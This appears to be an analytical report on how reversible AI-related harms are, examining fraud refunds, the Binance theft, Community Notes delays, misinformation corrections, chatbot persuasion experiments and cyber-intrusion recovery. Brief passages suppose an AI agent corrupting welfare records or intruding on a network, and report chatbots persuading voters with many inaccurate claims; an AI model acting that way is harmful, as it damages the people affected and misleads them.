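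Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six risks along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether it follows a linear path. Chin cites the OECD and EU lists, which both include reversibility, but does not adopt it. As a result, CBRN attacks and cyberattacks have identical profiles except that humans carry out the first, while humans or AI systems may carry out the second. The profiles don't show that technicians can often restore files encrypted in a cyberattack, whereas deaths from an epidemic are permanent.

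### Do incident records include recovery?

Records of real incidents could show how often people repair the damage. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories of harm, none of which concerns recovery. Each category has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, which a language model assigns using reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses a data export from the tracker with 30 severity ratings per incident, covering ten kinds of harm and three routes (direct, indirect and inferred). None of these ratings concerns recovery either.

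A closely related table from MIT FutureTech, which researchers used in a survey of experts, fully defines the levels for ten categories of harm. Only the definitions for environmental damage refer to reversibility, from "minor, reversible damage" at the lowest level to irreversible habitat damage at the fourth. Financial loss is classified by amount, so a $5 million theft is "substantial" whether the bank gets all of the money back the next day or none of it. Repair played a slightly larger part in an older scale in the AI Incident Database, which defined negligible harm as minor inconvenience or expense that is "easily remedied".

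Adding a recovery rating to the MIT AI Incident Tracker would take more work than adding a column. Mylius, who built the tool behind the tracker, estimated from spot checks in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's. The differences were more common where the rating depended on wording than where it depended on numbers. According to the tracker, its ratings now agree with expert consensus about as closely as two experts agree with each other. Even with better ratings, someone would have to return to each case later, because journalists often report a fraud or a data breach long before anyone knows how much the victims will recover.

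### What the label decides, and how to measure it

| Scheme | What reversibility helps to decide | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principles | Which abuses to address first | Whether victims can return to an equivalent situation |
| EU AI Act, Article 7 | Which uses to add to the high-risk list | Mostly settled in advance by the Act |
| European Commission | Which further risks are systemic, and when the two-day deadline applies | For systemic risks, whether repair takes extraordinary effort, resources or time |
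| OpenAI | Which capabilities to track and guard against | Whether a feasible remedy exists, unless the harm is immediate |
| Anthropic's constitution | Whether the model should help | The model's own judgement |
| Gomez and colleagues | Whether an incident needs an international response | Four layers of recovery |
| Khan and Prithula | How much moral weight a harm has | A rank from 1 to 11 |

None of these schemes provides a quantity that two assessors could calculate separately and compare. The European Commission's definition comes closest, because people can measure resources and time. But it has no threshold, so one assessor could call a $2 billion clean-up extraordinary and another could call it routine.

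Gomez and colleagues offer the most usable procedure. Their assessors check in turn whether people can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technical systems and restore society to its earlier state. Suppose an AI agent corrupts a country's welfare records. Officials disconnect it, take back the administrator accounts and restore the database from a backup. The incident passes the first three checks, but families who lost their homes while payments stopped may still have nowhere to live. A single yes-or-no label for reversibility would leave out either the repair or the remaining harm.

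When Gomez and colleagues applied all eight of their criteria to ten incidents, they escalated five, issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. Irreversibility was one reason they escalated a group of Russian influence campaigns, along with the pattern across incidents and their spread across borders. The test does not show that the four layers are reliable, because the same team designed and applied them. The team acknowledges that other assessors might decide differently.

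The team also considered including detection time but left it out because they considered it a property of the monitoring system, not of the incident. That is reasonable for sorting incidents that someone has already found, but comparing kinds of harm in advance requires detection time, since it is one of the times in the recovery condition.

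## How much of the money lost to AI-enabled fraud is recovered?

Fraud is a convenient first test of the recovery condition because banks record transfers and lost money can be replaced with other money. Investigators usually recover only a small share of the money from the criminals. In some countries banks refund most of what their customers lose, but the banks then bear the loss, and the criminals may still have the money.

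AI mainly reduces the work needed to deceive people. A fraudster can clone a relative's voice from a short recording or impersonate a finance director on a video call. Chatbots can keep up friendly conversations with thousands of people at once, which used to take a large team. The FBI also lists fake social media profiles and identity documents, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Once the victim has paid, the money moves through the same kinds of accounts as in other frauds. But people may take longer to detect a convincing impostor, and banks and police may have many more cases to handle.

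### From the payment to the freeze

Suppose a woman gets a call in what sounds like her son's voice. The caller says he has had an accident and needs $9,000 at once.

| Time | What happens | Money that banks could still freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | She sends $9,000, which arrives within seconds | $9,000 |
| 10:20 | The fraudster sends $6,000 of it on to a second bank | $9,000 |
| 14:00 | The fraudster spends $4,000 of that on bitcoin and moves the coins to a private wallet | $5,000 |
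| 15:00 | Her real son rings, and she realises what happened | $5,000 |
| 15:30 | She tells her bank, which sends a recall request to the bank that received the money | $5,000 |
| 16:30 | That bank freezes the remaining $3,000 and alerts the second bank | $5,000 |
| 17:30 | The second bank freezes the remaining $2,000 | $5,000 |

Her bank had little reason to stop the payment, since she made it herself with her own password. The recall is just a request, and the other bank can return only the money still in the account. The freeze contains the loss, but she doesn't get the $5,000 back until the banks, and perhaps a court, accept that it is hers.

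After 14:00, $4,000 could no longer be recovered, but the rest still could. If the victim had reported the fraud at 11:00, the second bank would have frozen its share by 13:00 and she could have recovered everything. Fraudsters move money on quickly because each further bank adds to the time needed to contain the fraud.

Detection took much longer in a fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm. In mid-January 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's finance chief in the UK, the South China Morning Post reported. He was suspicious at first, according to Fortune (2024), but a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and other colleagues persuaded him. Over a week he made 15 transfers to five accounts, worth HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million). Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that all of the money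 had gone by the time the police heard of the fraud on 29 January. Without the fake call, the employee's suspicion might have stopped the fraud before any money moved.

By August 2025 nobody had been publicly named or sentenced, according to ETC Journal (2025), and there is no public sign that Arup got any of the money back. The company said its operations were otherwise unaffected, so the harm to Arup was recoverable, with a residual loss of up to $25.6 million.

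### How much the FBI freezes

Americans reported losing $20.877 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, in just over a million complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The FBI also counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. PPC Land reports 22,364 of them, with losses of more than $893 million, or about 4% of the total. The FBI acknowledges that these figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and victims who never learn that a voice was cloned can't mention it in a complaint.

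The FBI's figures don't include a separate recovery rate for AI-enabled fraud, so the figures here cover fraud in general. The FBI's Recovery Asset Team tries to freeze stolen money before thieves can move it again. In 2025 the team acted on 3,900 cases of attempted theft worth more than $1.1 billion and froze $679 million. *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives this as a 58% success rate.

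That 58% applies only to the cases the team took on. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts total losses to online fraud at $17.7 billion, and the frozen money is about 4% of that. The team's average case involved nearly $300,000, while the average complaint to the FBI involved about $21,000, so the team seems to concentrate on large thefts. The true recovery rate could be higher than 4%, because banks and local police also freeze money without the team's help, or lower, because frozen money does not always go back to the victim.

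### How much British banks refund

In the UK, a fraud in which the victim makes the transfer is called an *authorised push payment* (APP) scam. Victims had no legal protection against these losses until 7 October 2024, according to Which?'s *New bank transfer fraud refund scheme sees 86% of losses refunded*. Since then, payment firms have had to refund victims within five business days in all but exceptional cases. The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it share the cost. The limit is £85,000 per claim, according to The Paypers.

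There are two sets of figures for what changed:

| Source of the figures | Refunded before the rules | Refunded after |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research for the regulator | 54% | 65% |
| The regulator's own data | 60% | 88% |

The research figures come from Regulation Tomorrow (2026). The 60% figure comes from the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) and covers scams that took place before the rules began, in cases that firms closed in 2024. The 88% figure, or £173 million, covers the first year of the rules and comes from The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year*. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Publication of 2024 APP scams data* (2025) warns against comparing the regulator's data from before and after the rules began.

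The researchers' 65% and the regulator's 88% are probably shares of different totals. The researchers found that losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, which implies a drop from roughly £348 million to £275 million. The £173 million in refunds is 63% of £275 million, close to the researchers' rate. If the same refunds are 88% of the regulator's total, that total is about £197 million. The regulator may have left out payments that the rules do not cover. The 65% figure is probably the better estimate of the share of all such losses that victims get back.

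The refunds come from payment firms, not from money recovered from criminals, and the firms may pass the cost on to their customers. Still, shifting losses to the firms can reduce the total if they are better able than victims to prevent fraud. If the researchers' rates are shares of the money lost, victims bore about £160 million of losses a year before the rules and £96 million after. The firms' refund costs fell only slightly, from about £188 million to £179 million, though these figures exclude what they spent on prevention.

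Some of the improvement might have happened without the rules. Losses in the first half of 2024, before the rules began, were already 18% lower than a year earlier, although firms may have been preparing for the change. The regulator found "no indication of people being significantly less cautious" now that they can count on a refund, according to FStech's *PSR reveals 88% of money lost to APP scams reimbursed* (2025).

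### Binance and the missing recall step

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. US authorities blame North Korea. AI seems to have played a limited part in the theft. Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigators had found that the thieves hijacked an AI tool during months of preparation. But Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found no evidence that AI agents were making decisions, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026). The theft is therefore better evidence about recovering cryptocurrency than about AI.

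A bank can act on a recall request by correcting its own records, but no institution can do this for bitcoin or ether. Many computers each keep a copy of the ledger, and they accept a transfer only if it carries a signature made with the secret key that controls the coins. Once thieves have moved coins to an address whose key only they hold, neither Binance nor any other company can sign a transfer to return them.

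Stablecoins are tokens that a company issues and tries to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The issuer can freeze them at a particular address, and sometimes move them without the holder's consent. In the Binance theft, the issuer Tether froze stolen tokens 37 minutes after they arrived, and Circle, another issuer, blocked $823 million before the thieves could convert it, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). Ari Redbord of the tracing company TRM Labs estimated that the two issuers had blocked about $2.4 billion within roughly an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026).

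More than three weeks later, the total had grown only to just over $2.9 billion, counting money frozen, seized and returned, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). If both estimates are right, the issuers contained more than four-fifths of that amount in the first hour. The department also asked a court to transfer ownership of about $1.17 billion to the government through forfeiture. Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026) points out that this money was already frozen, so it does not add to the total.

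Very little of the stolen money has been recovered. The first return was on 2 December, when a stablecoin issuer sent Binance about $27.8 million, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026). That is 0.4% of the amount stolen.

On 20 November, Elliptic could still see another $2.35 billion at addresses linked to the thieves, mostly in ether and bitcoin. Detection is almost immediate here because anyone can watch the ledger, but nobody can contain the stolen funds. The thieves were also converting other assets into bitcoin, which put the money beyond the reach of the token issuers. They had converted about $175 million by 7 November, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). They then began mixing the coins with other users' coins to hide their origin.

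Some of the rest could still be recovered. Thieves usually have to sell their coins through someone to get ordinary money, and an exchange can freeze the coins that reach it. Redbord said further recovery depends on finding the funds at exchanges in time. By late November, Elliptic had seen few signs that the thieves had turned the funds into usable cash.

Stablecoin issuers could make more transfers reversible, but they disagree about when to step in. After an earlier theft from the trading platform Drift, customers complained that Circle had done nothing while the stolen money moved. Its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, replied that freezing funds at the company's own discretion would create a "moral quandary" (Fortune, 2026). Circle says it acts only at the direction of police or courts. Waiting for an order protects holders from arbitrary freezes but delays containment. In September 2025,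 Circle said it was exploring transactions that could be reversed after a theft, according to crypto.news. This would help theft victims, but merchants who had already shipped goods would worry about buyers falsely claiming to have been robbed.

Two days after the theft, Binance (2026) said it would absorb the whole loss, using its emergency fund, part of an insurance fund and its own treasury. It had covered all the affected assets within about two weeks, according to The Korea Herald's *Binance says all asset losses from N. Korea-linked cyberattack covered* (2026). Its customers' losses were therefore reversible, even though the thieves had returned nothing. The FBI says that North Korea uses stolen cryptocurrency to support its government's illicit activities, which refunding customers does not prevent.

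### What a refund leaves out

Refund rules can cap what victims get back, and large losses are often life savings. Someone in the UK who loses a £200,000 pension to a single authorised push payment (APP) scam is entitled to a refund of at most £85,000. In the United States, people aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025, according to AARP (2026). Someone who has already retired often can't earn back part of a loss the way a 30-year-old can over the following decades.

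People who try to recover their money may lose more. In recovery scams, fraudsters pose as lawyers or officials and offer to get stolen cryptocurrency back. ASIS International (2026) reports that the FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about these scams in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion. That is about $133,000 per complaint, so some victims may have included their losses from the original fraud.

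These statistics measure only money, so they omit other damage. Victims may feel ashamed for years, and some have killed themselves. A refund may ease the distress, but it cannot undo a death. The woman in the example may also stop trusting calls from her son, including one about a real accident. It is hard to tell from loss figures how much fraud has already reduced trust in phone and video calls.

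### Could volume alone overwhelm a payment system?

A payment system can withstand individual frauds as long as it has enough staff to trace and recover the money and enough funds to cover the losses they can't recover. AI could strain both by multiplying the number of cases.

Suppose a team can handle 100 fraud cases a day and can recover the money in each only within 36 hours. If 90 cases arrive each day, it handles them all in time. If 110 arrive and the team works through them in order, the backlog grows by ten a day. After 30 days, a new case waits three days and the team recovers nothing. If the team instead takes the newest cases first, it still reaches 100 of every 110 in time. Higher volume alone can therefore make recovery collapse suddenly, but the recovery rate would fall gradually if the team took the newest cases first.

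The FBI's team already misses many cases. It took 3,900 actions, while people filed about 453,000 complaints of online fraud, though many of those may have involved too little money or come too late to pursue. If reported losses kept growing by 26% a year, they would double in three years.

Refund money can also run out. British officials had planned a limit of £415,000 per claim before settling on £85,000. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024) explains that a higher limit could threaten the financial soundness of payment firms. Smaller firms are the most exposed because receiving firms now share the cost of refunds, and in 2024 the fraud rate on money received by firms outside the 14 largest banking groups was 41 times the rate inside them. Binance has a similar problem. *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full*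 (Brooks, 2026) reports that the company's emergency fund was down to about $500 million by early December. That would cover about 8% of a second $6.3 billion theft, so customers would depend mostly on whatever remained in the company's treasury.

These are risks to particular firms, and there is little evidence that fraud is close to overwhelming a whole payment system. In the first nine months of the UK rules, firms resolved 84% of claims within five business days and 97% within 35 days, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. Ramsey reports in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* that the number of scams has also fallen by nearly 35,000 a year. If the volume of fraud did become unmanageable, banks could hold unusual payments for a day before sending them. That would give victims more time to notice a fraud, but it would also delay honest customers' payments.

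## Can false beliefs be corrected after AI-made misinformation spreads?

Corrections usually reduce false beliefs but don't eliminate them, and they often arrive after most of the audience has seen the original misinformation. People who believe something false also have to change their own minds, so no one else can reverse the harm for them in the way a bank can refund a fraud victim without catching the thief.

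### Content, belief and decision

Suppose that at 9:00 someone posts an AI-generated video of a panicked crowd outside a small bank, and customers start moving their savings elsewhere. The bank denies the story at 10:00, and the site deletes the video at 11:00. By evening nearly everyone knows the video was fake, but the bank ran out of cash at 13:00 and closed.

There was a different amount of time to remove the video, correct the belief it caused and stop the withdrawals. The site could delete the video at any time, although some people had saved copies. Customers could still learn the truth that evening or a month later. But the withdrawals had to stop before 13:00, and correcting people's beliefs after that could not reopen the bank.

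Even a quick correction might not stop a bank run set off by a fake video. No bank holds enough cash to repay all its customers at once, so a customer who knows the video is fake still has a reason to withdraw if other customers believe it. Deposit insurance or an emergency loan from the central bank would work better because it removes that reason.

Voting ends on a fixed date, so a voter who learns on Wednesday that a recording was forged cannot change the vote they cast on Tuesday. Courts occasionally order a new election, but the losing side usually has to wait years for another chance.

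In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media, and Dow futures, which track expected US share prices, dipped briefly before officials denied the story, according to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025). *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) uses the episode to illustrate how people can act on an image before anyone has checked it. Anyone who sold at the bottom could not reverse the sale, even after the denial.

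### Why corrections arrive late

Some of the best measurements of how long corrections take come from X, where volunteers write Community Notes that add context to misleading posts. X shows a note to everyone only after volunteers who usually disagree have rated it helpful. This rule guards against partisan notes but delays the publication of notes.

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) covers 237,677 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. When a post received a public note, the median delay was 18.1 hours. On average, these posts received half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours.

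In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated the notes' effect by comparing each of 6,757 posts that received a note in 2023 with posts that had spread in the same way but never received one.

| | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
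| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

The second column is much lower because most of the reposts, about three-quarters judging by the figures, came too early for the note to affect them. If the notes had appeared after only half of the reposts, the same 46.1% reduction would have cut the total by about 23%. As it was, the average post reached 2.73 million views.

Readers usually notice a misleading post on X well before it receives a Community Note. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,841 misleading posts that later received notes. On 99.4% of them, someone had posted a correcting comment before a volunteer wrote the note. Much of the delay comes from writing a note and getting people to agree on it. For health posts, *Better with Experience* (2026) found a median wait of six to seven hours for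 the first note and about as long again for a verdict. Volunteers rated only 10.1% of the notes helpful.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers about 150,000 misleading posts with images or video. AI-generated videos took a median of 11.3 hours to receive a first note, compared with 9.1 hours for real videos with misleading captions. AI-generated images were 56% more common among the most viral image posts than among image posts in general. But real videos with misleading captions were still about six times as common as AI-generated videos.

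AI can also write the corrections. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on the notes system, reports that a single AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown to the public in June 2026. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time. However, people still have to rate the notes, so faster writing removes only part of the delay. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) tested a different AI writer. Its successful notes took a median of 7.4 hours to earn a helpful rating, compared with 5.9 hours for human notes, though the difference could be due to chance.

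### What a correction leaves behind

Misinformation can go on affecting people's reasoning after a clear and credible correction, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. For example, if a newspaper reports that a bridge closed because its engineer took bribes, and later reports that the engineer was innocent, readers may remember the correction yet still mention corruption when asked why the bridge closed. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) tested whether corrections work better when they explain that the falsehood began as a lie or an honest mistake, and found no evidence that they do.

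Researchers estimate how well corrections work in general by combining many experiments in a meta-analysis. They often express the result as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. If a correction has an effect of *d* = 0.39, the average person who saw it believes the falsehood less strongly than about 65% of people who did not see it.

Estimates of how well corrections work vary widely. In 2017, Chan and colleagues found a very large effect, with a d between 1.14 and 1.33. *How to Unring the Bell*, by Walter and Murphy, found a moderate effect, equivalent to a d of about 0.75. It also found that political misinformation was harder to correct than health misinformation, and real falsehoods harder than ones invented for an experiment. In 2023, Chan and Albarracín reported that attempts to debunk scientific misinformation had, on average, failed. After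 corrections to the data, their estimate was 0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this result came from averaging two different measures. Some experiments compared people who saw a falsehood and its correction with people who saw only the falsehood, which measures how much the correction helped. Others compared people who saw both with people who had never seen the falsehood, which measures how much false belief remained. The meta-analysis counted the remaining belief as a negative effect and averaged it with the improvement.

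In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) separated how much corrections reduced false belief from how much false belief remained. Corrections reduced it by 0.48, and 0.39 remained. Simmons compares averaging the two results to averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the five more they had hoped to lose, which would suggest that the diet did nothing.

Chan and Albarracín (2025) say in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that they never claimed corrections have no effect, and they give the effect of correction alone as 0.39. They also defend the pooling, arguing that experiments in which corrections failed seem to be missing from the published record, so an average of the correction results alone may be too high. That is a good reason to suspect that 0.39 is an overestimate, but it is still more relevant than 0.11 to whether corrections reduce false belief.

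The false belief that remains after a correction is the residual harm. The sum of Simmons's two figures is not a reliable basis for concluding that corrections remove slightly more than half of the damage. Only 28% of the experiments measured both, and Simmons warns against relying on any of these averages because the studies are so different.

Corrections can also wear off. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* tested corrections on people who had not already seen the falsehood. After a week, the corrections no longer reduced people's reliance on the misinformation, but they did not increase it either. Fact-checkers therefore have little reason to fear that denying a rumour will spread it.

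### How long does persuasion by a chatbot last?

A note on a misleading post can warn everyone who sees the post, but a conversation with a chatbot is private. If the chatbot tells a voter something false, there may be no one else to notice.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the conversations shifted opinion by an average of 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or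 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. In the most persuasive conditions, they made about 22 per conversation, and roughly 30% of those were inaccurate. But telling a model to make things up did not significantly increase its persuasiveness, so correcting only the false claims might leave much of the change in opinion intact.

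Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments on candidate support with about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report shifts of two to three points on a 100-point scale. Trump supporters who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot moved by almost four points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Real voters can close the chat, so the effect in a campaign may be smaller.

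Most of the change faded:

| Experiment | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with GPT-4o | About 10 points | 36–42% after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, US candidates | 2–3 points | About a third after one month |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |

In the last of these studies, the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, so the AI's effect lasted at least as well as theirs. Opinions mostly drifted back without anyone correcting them. Persuasion is therefore more recoverable than the immediate effects suggest, but a campaign that talks to voters in the last week before an election needs the effect to last only a few days.

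Actions do not fade in the same way, because a signature on a petition still counts after the signer has lost interest. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments with 14,779 British adults in which conversations with AI made people more likely to sign real petitions and donate money. The effects on attitudes and behaviour were not correlated, so a survey of opinions could miss the harm.

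AI models can also reduce false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with an AI model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. This may be because the model could respond to each person's own evidence, which a general fact-check cannot do.

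Other benefits have been less durable. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* found that such conversations did not give people a lasting ability to spot falsehoods themselves, so they may need help again with the next false claim. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats spent five minutes chatting with an AI about either how Republicans think about environmental policy or cats and dogs. The political chat raised their warmth towards Republicans by almost ten points more than the chat about cats and dogs, but most of that gain had disappeared a week later.

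### The 2026 midterm elections

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 US midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Deck (2026).

Much of this spending may have come late in the campaign. In early October, Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, had found less than half of the final amount. Ten days later, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 ads and at least $137 million in spending (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). Some of the increase probably comes from older ads that the researchers had only just found. But a false ad that first runs in late October leaves very little time for a correction.

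More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Franz and Ridout attribute many of the missing labels to a patchwork of state laws. A label would tell voters how an ad was made, but not whether it is true. A campaign can use AI to draw a harmless background, and it can lie in an ad that it labels correctly. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* gives an example from Chongqing, where a false report of a bridge collapse carried an explicit AI label.

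None of these counts measures votes, so they cannot show whether AI-generated ads changed any election result. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising in general changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. If an ad persuaded 0.5% of two million voters to switch from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 20,000 votes, enough to decide a very close race but not most others. Even in a close race, it would be hard to prove that the ad was responsible, because both sides would have been advertising for months.

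### When nobody is deceived

Correcting false beliefs does little good if the harm doesn't depend on them. Suppose a teenager's classmates pass around a nude picture of her that one of them made with AI. Even though they all know it is fake, she is humiliated and may stop going to school.

She mainly needs containment. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. But the posts on X received half of their early reposts within six hours, and the 48 hours begin only after she has found the image and complained. Sites can also store a digital fingerprint of the image and block new uploads that match it. This does not remove copies from her classmates' phones, and the person who made the image can generate another with a different fingerprint.

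She may recover, since a court can award damages and people around her can help her return to school, but she can never be sure every copy is gone. The case resembles the leaked psychiatric notes, except that the picture reveals nothing true about her, and proving it false does not repair the harm.

### Is lost trust harder to restore than a false belief?

Some researchers worry more that people will stop believing genuine recordings than that they will believe fakes. A politician caught on video could then escape blame by calling the video AI-generated. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the *liar's dividend*. Lost trust might be especially hard to restore because people who distrust all evidence would have no reason to accept a correction based on it.

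General suspicion could also cause more mistakes than it prevents. Suppose someone sees 1,000 news videos, of which 20 are fake. If suspicion leads them to reject all 20 fakes and one in ten of the genuine videos, they avoid 20 false beliefs but dismiss 98 true reports.

Technical tools offer only partial help. Chrysidis and colleagues found that software for detecting AI-generated images became less accurate as image generators improved. Watermarks, hidden signals that some AI companies add to their images, can confirm where a picture came from. But *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* notes that a picture without one could be a real photograph or could come from a tool that adds no watermark.

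The direct evidence that people are losing trust is weaker than the argument that they are. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians gained support by falsely dismissing written reports of a scandal as fake, but the tactic was largely ineffective against video and did not reduce general trust in the media. In the data from X, people with different views also still agreed about evidence. Volunteers reached a verdict on 36% of the posts with AI-generated videos, compared with 30% of those with miscaptioned real ones.

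Neither result rules out a slower decline in trust. The liar's dividend experiments predate the latest video generators, and a single survey cannot show what years of exposure to fakes would do. The figures from X include only fakes that somebody noticed, and Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that volunteers may agree quickly because current fakes contain visible flaws. I would therefore treat a general collapse of trust as a plausible harm that would be hard to reverse, but this research has not shown that it is happening.

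## Which cyber intrusions can be contained and repaired?

Intrusions that stop computers or alter records are often reversible, because technicians can replace damaged files with exact copies. Data theft can't be reversed, and damaged machinery needs to be repaired or replaced.

### From discovery to repair

Suppose an intruder breaks into a water company's network, changes some customers' bills and shuts down the billing system. The company responds in five steps, which may overlap. The steps would be much the same if the intruder were an AI agent acting without instructions.

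| Step | What the staff do | What this can fully undo |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice the intruder and find the affected machines | Nothing yet |
| Isolate | Disconnect those machines | Nothing, but it stops the damage spreading |
| Remove access | Close the intruder's accounts and change passwords | The intruder's control, if the staff find every way in |
| Restore | Reinstall software and copy files from a clean backup | Damage to files, except for work done since the backup |
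| Patch | Install an update that fixes the flaw | The flaw, but not anything the intruder did with it |

Isolating a machine can make the disruption worse for a while, because customers can't use it while it's disconnected. Patching doesn't remove an intruder already inside, but if the staff restore the billing system without patching it, the intruder can get back in the same way.

A long detection time can make the damage harder to undo, even if the intruder does nothing in the meantime. Suppose the company keeps 30 daily backups. If the intruder got in 14 days ago, about 16 of the backups are older than the intrusion, so the company can restore one and re-enter two weeks of payments. If the intruder got in 122 days ago, every backup dates from after the break-in, so the staff have to check the data in any backup they use and get clean software elsewhere.

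### How long intruders go unnoticed

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, reports that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Security specialists call this period the *dwell time*. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities. Mandiant (2026) attributes the overall rise largely to intruders who stay hidden for long periods, often in network devices that lack the usual monitoring.

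The median dwell time was 146 days in 2015, according to Fixed Intel, so detection has become much faster. Part of the improvement may come from an increase in attacks where a gang locks a company's files and demands a ransom. The demand reveals the intrusion, so the dwell time ends without the victim having to detect anything.

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases, up from 43%. An outside party told them in another 34%, and the rest presumably heard from the attackers. The median dwell time was nine days when victims found the intruder and 25 days when an outside party did.

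The longest intrusions can also outlast the evidence of when they began. Kutscher describes one kind of malicious software that stayed hidden for nearly 400 days and often survived standard clean-up. Many companies delete their activity logs after 90 days, so investigators may not know when the intruder arrived, and therefore which backups are clean.

Some criminals leave very little time to respond. Often one group breaks in and passes its access to another, which does the serious damage. The median time between the break-in and the handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A company that once had hours to act on a minor alert may now be able to stop the intrusion only with an automated response.

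### Four kinds of damage

If an intruder only disrupts a service, such as a company's billing system, the company can restore it and send the bills late. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) describes a survey of 2,158 organisations that had suffered a ransomware attack, in which criminals try to lock a victim's files and demand payment. Of these organisations, 55% recovered fully within a week and 83% within a month, while 3% took longer than three months. The attackers encrypted data in 56% of cases. Among those victims, 66% used backups to get data back, 48% paid and got data back, some did both, and 2% recovered nothing.

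The survey probably makes recovery look a little easier than it is, because its recovery times include organisations that stopped the attack before it encrypted anything and leave out firms that went out of business. The median cost of recovery, excluding any ransom, was $375,000, but the mean was $1.7 million, so a minority of victims paid far more than the typical one.

A backup can restore altered records if someone notices the change and knows roughly when it happened. Small changes are harder to notice. If an intruder deletes all of a water company's bills, the staff will notice that morning, but if the intruder adds 3% to one bill in fifty, they may not notice for a year. By then the company may have cut off customers for debts they never owed. It can correct the bills in an afternoon, but it can't undo the harm to families who spent months without water.

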